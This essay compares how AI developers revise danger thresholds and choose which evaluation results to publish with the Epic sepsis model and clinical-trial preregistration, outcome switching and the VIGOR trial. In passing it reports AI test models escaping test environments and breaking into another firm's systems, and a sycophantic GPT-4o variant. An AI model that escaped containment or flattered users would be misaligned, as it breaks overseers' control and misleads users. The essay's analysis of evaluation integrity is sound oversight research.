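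In *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, Gonzales (2026) reports that the slowdown extended beyond Astra to OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment and its largest planned training run. In its August 18 statement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which it said Astra had played no part. The threshold was therefore not the only cause, and OpenAI might have paused without one because its test models had just broken into another firm's systems. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, The Next Web counts at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered, and doubts that the pause would survive commercial pressure.

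OpenAI held up its largest training run for a reason written into its own rules. This is stronger evidence that a threshold affects what a company does than any wording in a framework. The delay was short, and OpenAI published Astra's system card in September. Outsiders cannot tell how much sooner the model would have appeared otherwise, and the announcement also advertised the model's strength.

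OpenAI also set a different burden of proof from Anthropic's, acting because it could not rule the danger out. In February, Anthropic had written that cleanly ruling out a crossing was difficult and the margin unclear, yet it still determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. As a precaution, it wrote the sabotage report. That cost much less than stopping a training run, and a company can more easily give itself the benefit of the doubt when the safeguard is expensive.

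### Honest revision and convenient revision

Companies wrote these thresholds before anyone knew how the models would develop. A threshold based on AI replacing one whole employee, for example, is a poor fit for a model like Opus 4.6. Some of Anthropic's staff said that, with some guidance, it could finish a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day, but it lacked "taste" and lost track of large codebases. If a company could never revise its thresholds, it would have to keep applying measures it knew to be wrong, some of them too lenient.

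A company may change a danger threshold to correct an error or because the change suits it, and it can describe both changes in the same words. The date of the change helps to tell them apart. A company can fit the threshold to a model's results only if it makes the change after testing the model, much as a researcher can switch the outcome a clinical trial measures after seeing the data. Because developers test models throughout training, the date of the first results matters more than the launch date, but companies seldom publish when they got those results.

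A company that changes a rule can remove much of the doubt by also reporting the result under the old one. For three of Anthropic's changes, readers can determine the result under the old rule from the company's documents.

| Old measure | What replaced it | Result under the old measure |
|---|---|---|
| Virology trial: fewer than 25% critical failures is a warning sign | Fewer than 10% | 37% with Opus 4.6, so no warning |
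| Research tasks: a score below 0.6 rules the threshold out | Anthropic reports the score but no longer relies on it | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview all scored above 0.6 |
| Threshold: replaces one entry-level researcher | Replaces all research staff, or dramatically speeds up progress | 5 of 18 employees gave Mythos Preview at least a 50% chance within three months |

The first change is harmless for Opus 4.6. The second was reasonable, because a pass never meant that a model had crossed the threshold, but it left Anthropic without an automated test that could rule out a crossing. Only the third could matter. Anthropic considered the survey consistent with Mythos Preview falling short of an entry-level researcher, so by its interpretation the conclusion would have been the same under the old threshold. The survey is weak support for that interpretation, because its lowest bar was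 50% and it had no agreed pass mark.

All three changes made it harder for a model to count as dangerous. Companies that revise thresholds only to correct mistakes should sometimes need to lower one, so a long run of changes in the same direction is a reason for suspicion even if each has a good explanation. Three changes are too few to establish such a pattern, and the new duty to write a case about misaligned goals makes the rules stricter.

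The old rule should also stay in force until the new one is ready. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it paused under its existing framework instead of first rewriting the definition of Critical so that Astra fell below it.

None of this helps much if only the company judges whether its reasons are good. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report.

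## Selecting which test results to report in machine learning

Even if a developer doesn't change its thresholds, it can choose which results to compare with them. Building a model involves many versions, tests and settings, and the developer publishes only a small part of the results. The report can mislead even if every figure in it is accurate, because readers don't see the omitted results.

### How picking the best score inflates it

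Every test score contains some luck. A model that can answer half of all possible questions will score slightly above or below 50% on any particular set of 600, typically by about 2 points. Suppose a company trains ten variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 50%. It tests each one on a fresh set of questions and publishes the highest result. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. The standard deviation here is the typical error of 2 points, so the expected result is

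50 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 53.1.

| Equally good variants tested | Average luck in the best score, in standard deviations | With noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

The company has gained 3 points without faking a run or improving the model. If all ten variants answer the same questions, chance affects their scores in partly the same way, so the gain is smaller.

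Variants usually differ in quality too. If their true scores also vary by a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten will appear about 4.4 points better than the average variant. Half of that lead reflects real quality, and the rest is luck that would disappear in a second test. Choosing the winner is therefore sensible, but it is a mistake to publish the score that decided the choice instead of testing the winner again.

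### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score that accounts for each opponent's strength. A lead of 50 points means users prefer the higher-ranked model about 57% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under false names and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

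To estimate the advantage, the researchers simulated a provider that keeps only its best score. The paper's detailed account gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but its summary gives 100 points for 10 variants. Both figures depend on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had to assume.

They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

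LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated numbers came from an arbitrary assumption. Its own analysis finds that a provider testing 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, but a provider that picks its best score is exploiting luck within those margins. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points from luck alone.

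The two sides are partly measuring different things. New votes remove the effect of luck in choosing a variant but preserve any real difference between variants. LMArena considers it good that its site helps companies find their best model, though "best" here means best at pleasing the site's voters. OpenAI's A/B tests had similarly favoured a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A provider that tests 27 variants can find the one voters like most, which gives it an advantage over a provider that submits a single model.

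LMArena denies favouring anyone. It says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger labs submit more because they build more. The researchers also have an interest, since several work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after their own model seemed to appear in too few contests.

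After the criticism, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, and would mark retired models. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would also label the score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The label addresses scores inflated by luck, but a provider that tests exactly ten variants avoids it and can still expect its best score to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average by chance. LMArena did not adopt the main proposal from Singh and colleagues, which was to publish every score permanently, including those of variants the provider abandons.

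### Baselines, prompts and number of attempts

A developer with only one model still has choices to make, including the baseline, which is the older or rival model it compares its own with. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Only 8 reran the rival models under a single set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, but it means a difference in scores may come from the testing procedure rather than the models.

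*dQwen3.5* (2026) reports competing models' previously published scores alongside new scores from its own reruns. Over 18 comparisons, the typical difference was about 2 points, but on two coding tests it was about 13. Dream-7B's score fell from 57.9 to 44.5 because its developers had used different settings for generating or processing answers. Neither score is wrong, but developers who rerun competing models benefit when those models do badly, so it helps to publish both scores.

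A low baseline makes any improvement look larger. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed a form of training had improved models' reasoning. The replicators saw no such improvement, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the untrained models than others had.

Test results also depend on the prompt. Most models do better when the prompt asks them to work through a problem in steps, but Google's PaLM often did worse. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a reader who trusted the announcement of PaLM would have ranked it above an earlier OpenAI model that most people now consider better. The article adds that such exaggeration need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how good a model is.

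Developers can also choose which questions to test a model on. *Made in Hungary* (2026) found that the makers of Racka, a Hungarian language model, had scored it on a benchmark's public practice questions, while the official leaderboard uses hidden ones. Racka's makers disclosed this only in a table caption. The makers of another model, ChatPuli, had trained it on 7,344 prompts from the same benchmark and openly reported doing so.

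The number of attempts can change a result more than any of these. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model managed more than about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 the following April and found that it solved about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the one it released, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's chief research officer had disclosed the "aggressive" computing settings at the announcement, but customers could not buy the version that scored over 25%.

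An earlier OpenAI model, o1, also did much worse in outside testing. Reiter (2025) describes a test by Alejandro Cuadron on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### When a low score is the convenient one

Developers have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous abilities, because a high score may oblige them to add safeguards or delay the launch. They can get a low score without hiding any results by giving the model a poor prompt, few tools or a single attempt. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out everything a model can do.

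Suppose a model completes a step of a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. It will almost certainly fail a single test, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The best of many attempts is the right result to report for a dangerous ability, because an attacker needs only one success. Heavy computing made o3's mathematics score a poor guide for customers, but it would be appropriate in a test of how dangerous the model could be.

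In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported such tests. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that the companies did too little to elicit their models' capabilities, therefore underestimated them, and shared too little for outsiders to tell by how much. The companies also seldom explained why their models' results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

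Stein-Perlman's earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, gives examples. OpenAI ran four biology tests on o3. The model scored near the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing its High threshold for biology, but did not say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, although Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had under-elicited the model on at least one test.

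These criticisms show that the published evidence was weak, not that the models were dangerous. A test of biology knowledge cannot show whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and Anthropic found a similar gap between test scores and real work when it assessed Opus 4.6. But a company that treats low scores as reassuring should either treat high scores as worrying or explain why they are not.

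### Which safety results developers publish

Developers also decide whether to report a safety test at all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but that results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as safety, fairness and factual accuracy, remain sparse. Most entries in its table of these benchmarks are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two, according to AI-Radar's *The Global AI Landscape*. An empty entry could mean that the developer did not publish its result, good or bad, or did not run the test.

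*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them independent, across seven subjects including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or were legally required. This suggests neglect more than concealment, but commercial interest still determines which results appear. Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from or what it paid the people who moderated it.

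A developer that publishes a safety score can choose favourable test conditions. According to Stanford HAI, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate benchmark in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by reporting measures that do little to improve safety. It recommends outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models. However, *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

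### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have more experience than AI labs checking a vendor's figures on a product in use. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the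 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%.

Much of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, when they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

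Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients, and it could not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Epic also noted that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. That is a real benefit, but the model raised alerts during about 38 hospital stays for each such patient.

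In a 2024 study, Epic's sepsis model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert is most useful at that early stage, when the model did little better than chance.

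Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. They found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, similar to Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one in all four systems. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

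The study followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. There are good technical reasons for this, but at Michigan it removed 30% of the sepsis cases, for which the model gives no reliable warning. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

Independent researchers also have to choose how to count predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals without training it on local data. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. It fell to 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately, as a clinician would see them, and to 0.53 when they also assumed that staff mute alerts for eight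 hours after each one.

### Shared tests with hidden questions

A shared test with hidden questions takes several of these choices away from the builder. Someone else picks the questions and settings, and the builder cannot train on the answers. To measure the effect of such training, Singh and colleagues replaced 70% of a model's training examples with material from Chatbot Arena. The model's win rate on a related fixed test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result does not carry over to its own leaderboard because an AI judge scored the test. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve on one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

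The results for the second version of Epic's model are encouraging because Epic's figures agreed with those of outside evaluators once both used a standard definition and the evaluators tested the model on new patients. The model had also changed, however, so the agreement can't be attributed to the standard definition alone.

Hidden test questions also need an owner who keeps them hidden. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and commissioned 300 of its problems, and concedes that Epoch AI had not made the relationship clear enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI saw many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, but that Epoch AI kept a separate set private. Epoch AI can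 use that set to check whether a model does better on the problems its developer has seen.

Keeping test questions secret does not stop a developer from testing many variants of a model and reporting only the best score. Chatbot Arena's users bring new questions every day, yet companies could still choose among 27 variants. Singh and colleagues suggest publishing every score and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. The limit helps less than full publication, because the best of three equally good variants still gains 0.85 standard deviations from luck on average. Full publication lets readers see how many tries a score took. A developer could also commit in advance to the test, the settings and the number of variants, as researchers do when they preregister a clinical trial.

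## Fixing the measure before the result in clinical trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials used to decide whether their own products reach patients, so they have much the same conflict of interest as an AI developer testing its own model. Medicine's main defence is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record what a trial will measure, and how, before anyone sees the data. The most important entry is the primary endpoint, the outcome that will be used to judge the treatment.

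### Why researchers name an endpoint in advance

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk that a useless treatment will appear to work on any one endpoint. If they test ten independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40%. With 20 endpoints it is 64%. Real endpoints are usually related (patients who have fewer heart attacks also tend to live longer), which makes the risk somewhat smaller.

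Researchers who test ten endpoints can keep the overall risk of a false positive to about 5% by accepting only a 0.5% risk on each. But readers can make this correction only if they know about all ten. If a company publishes one success and leaves out nine failures, the success looks as strong as if the company had tested nothing else. The problem resembles publishing only the best score of many models, except that a single treatment gets many chances to pass.

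A trial plan can name a single endpoint and still leave its definition open. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition the treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77%, and under another by 6%. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. A plan that just says "bleeding" therefore lets researchers choose a definition after seeing the results, though the reanalysis did not show that the original researchers had picked a favourable one.

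### From protocol to publication

A trial begins with a protocol that sets out the treatments, the number of patients and the endpoints. An ethics committee reviews it before the first patient joins. The researchers then enter the main details in a public registry, which records the date. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005, a committee of leading medical editors began requiring trials to be registered in advance to be considered for publication.

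Registry entries are often vague. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) had people check 538 endpoints that researchers had registered in advance. Only 12.8% had a complete definition, including what instrument the researchers would use and how they would turn its readings into a result.

A statistical analysis plan details the calculations, including how the researchers will treat missing data, which patients they will count and when they will stop counting. They should finish it before they learn which patients received which treatment.

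Blinding hides which treatment each patient is receiving from patients, doctors and the people who judge outcomes, so that their hopes don't influence what they report. It also protects the choice of endpoint, because a researcher who doesn't know which group is doing better can't tell which change of endpoint would make the drug look better. Someone must still watch for harm while the trial runs, so large trials often have an independent data monitoring committee that can see the results for each group.

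The last check comes at the journal. Under CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, authors should report every planned primary and secondary endpoint, and disclose and explain any change they made after the trial began. The guideline therefore allows changes as long as authors disclose them.

### How often endpoints change

Outcome switching means reporting a different endpoint from the one named before the trial, without disclosing the change. Detecting it requires the original plan. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared 102 published trials with the protocols that Danish ethics committees had reviewed in 1994 and 1995. Of the 82 trials with a primary endpoint, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy, such as a primary endpoint that had been dropped, added or demoted. None of the articles on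 those 51 trials mentioned a change. Of the 49 researchers who replied when asked whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 said no, although their trial documents showed that they had.

The study's evidence about motive is less clear. In 16 of the 51 trials the changes favoured statistically significant results, in 14 they favoured non-significant ones, and in the rest the direction was mixed or unknown. Some of the protocols were also badly written. Selective reporting of details was the stronger sign of bias. The odds that researchers fully reported an outcome were 2.4 times as high if it was significant, and for outcomes that measured harm, the odds were 4.7 times as high for significant ones.

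Later research finds that the problem is smaller but still common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review of 89 articles, estimates that 29 to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary endpoint. Only 4 to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one. In the newest review, published in November 2026, Prieto and colleagues also estimate about a third, but this is weak confirmation because they did not search the literature systematically and drew on many of the same older studies.

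Changes to a trial's endpoints are most suspicious when they come after the data are in. In October 2026, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* reported on 51 trials with substantive changes to their outcomes. In 61% of them, researchers recorded a change in the registry after they had finished collecting data for the primary endpoint. In 90% of the trials, researchers disclosed the change in neither the registry nor the article. Some late entries may record earlier decisions, but an outsider cannot tell which.

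Trials that change their primary endpoint tend to report more favourable results. The drug bulletin Prescrire describes a study in which results favoured the drug in 61% of 145 trials with a changed primary endpoint, compared with 51% of 610 trials without one. The difference is real but not overwhelming, and researchers made some of the changes for good reasons.

### What happened when someone told the journals

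In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct the record. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial in five leading journals listed as endorsing CONSORT. They compared each article with the protocol or, if no early protocol was public, with the registry entry. They treated any openly declared change as correct reporting. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies, and the team wrote to the journal about each of those trials.

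| Journal | Trials checked | Letters needed | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The two journals that rejected every letter said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, yet articles across the five journals added an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes each, without disclosing that they were new.

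Trial authors should disclose a change to their plan, even if the plan turned out to be wrong or was poorly registered. Editors at *Annals* wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Later work by Ying and colleagues confirms the problem with registry entries.

Journals also have interests of their own, since they compete for important trials and may lose them by being strict. In July 2005 *JAMA* began requiring independent statistical analysis of industry-funded studies. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement* compares the three years before the change with the three years after. Commercially funded trials fell from 107 to 63 at *JAMA*, while they rose from 155 to 196 at the *New England Journal* and from 106 to 129 at *The Lancet*. The obvious explanation is that companies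 avoided *JAMA*, though the figures don't prove it.

### Fewer successes after registration

Heart research provides striking evidence for preregistration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

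All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary endpoint. If they had been free to choose the primary endpoint after seeing the results, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

The study can't establish that registration caused the whole drop, because anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, which rules out tougher comparisons as the main cause, but there may have been fewer promising new heart drugs to test. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started by 1999, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their researchers cannot have registered there before starting. Registration could still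 have held them to an endpoint when they wrote up their results, but other rules on reporting were becoming stricter in the same years.

### Whether industry trials do worse

Company funding is associated with results that favour the company. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for writing trial protocols, repeats the second figure as a warning about funders.

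Outcome switching does not seem to be the main reason. A journal version of the Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), found that industry studies did better on blinding and did not differ from other studies in the risk of selective outcome reporting. The 2023 systematic review estimated that industry-funded studies were 9 to 39% less likely to have an outcome discrepancy.

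The pattern reverses if one counts edits to the registry entry. Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, compared early and final entries for 27,227 trials of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Primary endpoints changed after the trial started in 47.7% of industry-funded trials and 32.9% of the others.

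Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined trials at German university hospitals for edits to the registry entry and for mismatches between the final entry and the article. Industry sponsors were more likely than others to have edited the entry (47% against 14%), but the researchers found no significant link between the sponsor and a mismatch. They suggest that companies may be keeping their entries up to date. That is better than leaving entries out of date, but it means that an article can match its entry because the company changed the entry. In 41 of the 292 trials the researchers compared with their articles, only the edit history showed that the endpoint had changed.

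Industry trials do not clearly switch outcomes more often than other trials, and may do so less. Lundh and colleagues conclude that standard checks for bias cannot explain the industry's more favourable results. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising. The rest probably arises before registration, when the sponsor decides which rival drug to test against, at what dose and for how long. Preregistration makes it hard for a sponsor to change the question after seeing the results, but does not prevent it from choosing a question that favours its drug from the start.

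### The two cut-off dates in VIGOR

Merck's VIGOR trial shows that a measure fixed in advance can still be convenient for the company running the trial. Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller that it hoped would cause less stomach damage than older drugs. In 1999 it began comparing Vioxx with one of those drugs, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The primary endpoint was serious stomach and upper-gut events such as bleeding ulcers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. On Vioxx, 56 patients had these events, roughly half the 121 on naproxen.

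The article also reported more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, 17 against 4. It suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, but the trial could not test this because it had no placebo group. It also said that the difference was concentrated in the small group of patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among the other patients, there were 9 heart attacks against 4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

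Merck stopped counting heart events on February 10, 2000, but went on counting stomach events until March 9. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after the February cutoff but before the trial ended. Including them brought the total to 20 heart attacks on Vioxx, against 4 in the comparison group. All three patients were outside the aspirin group, so the count among patients outside that group became 12 against 4.

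In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, saying that at least two of the authors had known of the three heart attacks months before publication. They said that leaving these out had understated the risk and made it look, misleadingly, as if it applied only to patients who needed aspirin. The authors replied that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date Merck had set before anyone analysed the results, that including them would have broken the plan, and that they did not change the conclusions. Merck had also reported the heart attacks to the FDA in 2000. The editors countered that a trial should not stop counting a drug's possible harms a month before it stops counting its benefits, and that Merck had told neither them nor the academic authors about the two dates.

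Sticking to a cut-off date is normally good practice, since a researcher who extends the count whenever the extra cases look interesting can steer the result. The early date also applied to both drugs, so it did not necessarily distort the comparison between them. But it made the harm look smaller beside the benefit, because the benefit was counted for an extra month. The need to verify heart events would not explain the different dates, since Merck had to verify stomach events too. The paper could have kept 17 as the planned figure and added a sentence about the other three.

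The date was set in advance, but by then Merck had some warning about the heart results. Its original plan had no separate analysis of heart events. The company drew one up during the trial, after the data monitoring committee had seen more heart problems with Vioxx and asked for it. Merck's blinded staff did not have the figures, but they could tell from the request that the heart results might be a problem.

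Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking it. That trial undermined the theory that naproxen explained the whole difference, but it could not show whether Merck had chosen the February date in good faith.

### What a data monitoring committee can do

A data monitoring committee usually has a few doctors and at least one statistician, and it meets at intervals during the trial. The sponsor can attend an open session about recruitment and data quality, but leaves before the closed session. In the closed session, the members see deaths, side effects and often the main endpoint for each treatment group. The sponsor and the doctors running the trial should not see these data.

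Testing the data repeatedly during a trial creates much the same problem as testing multiple endpoints. If a committee tests a useless drug at the 5% level five times as the data build up, the chance of at least one false success is about 14%. Committees therefore agree beforehand on stopping rules that require very strong evidence in the early tests. The rules for harm are often looser, since a committee may reasonably stop a trial over a danger it has not fully proved.

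The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor decides. The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), which drug regulators and industry agreed on in 2025, gives the committee this advisory role and leaves it to the sponsor to set the committee up.

Under the FDA's 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees, which the agency proposed to update in 2024, independent members should not have helped design the trial and should have no role in running it beyond the committee. They should also have no financial or other important ties to the sponsor that could influence their judgement, or appear to, though the sponsor may pay them for their committee work. Preferably, an outside statistician should prepare the closed reports. An older ICH guideline on statistics, E9, allows company representatives on a committee if written procedures define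 their role and limit what they pass on to colleagues.

A sponsor still has influence over a committee that meets the formal definition, because it selects and pays the members, usually drafts the charter that sets out their powers, and supplies the data. Members who want to be appointed again also have a reason to avoid challenging the sponsor.

By November 1999, the safety committee for the VIGOR trial could see that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue and asked for an analysis of heart events. That decision was defensible, because the committee could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. But NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chairman and his wife owned about $73,000 of stock in Merck, the maker of Vioxx, and that around the end of the trial he signed a contract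 to consult for the company for 12 days at $5,000 a day. These ties gave outsiders much less reason to trust the decision.

### Carrying the method over to AI monitoring

A clinical trial tests one unchanging drug to answer one question, and then it ends. A deployed AI system, its users and their requests may change every week, and nobody can list in advance every harm that will appear. If a company froze its list of metrics, it would keep missing new harms and could use its plan as an excuse. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a strict rule against adding endpoints would have prevented it from adding one later.

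A drug company hopes for a significant difference, but a company monitoring its own product hopes to find none. It can make that result more likely by choosing one measure that is unlikely to show anything, or a sample too small to detect a rare harm, and has no need to search ten endpoints for a lucky success. Outside VIGOR's aspirin group, for example, there were 12 heart attacks against 4, and even that threefold difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level. A preregistered safety metric therefore needs a definition, a stated sample size and the smallest increase that the company expects to detect.

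Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a team tests a single metric on fresh data every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. After several false alarms, raising the threshold will seem reasonable, but the new threshold may also hide a real problem. Trial statisticians deal with this by deciding, before they first look at the data, how strong the evidence must be at each look, and a product team could do the same.

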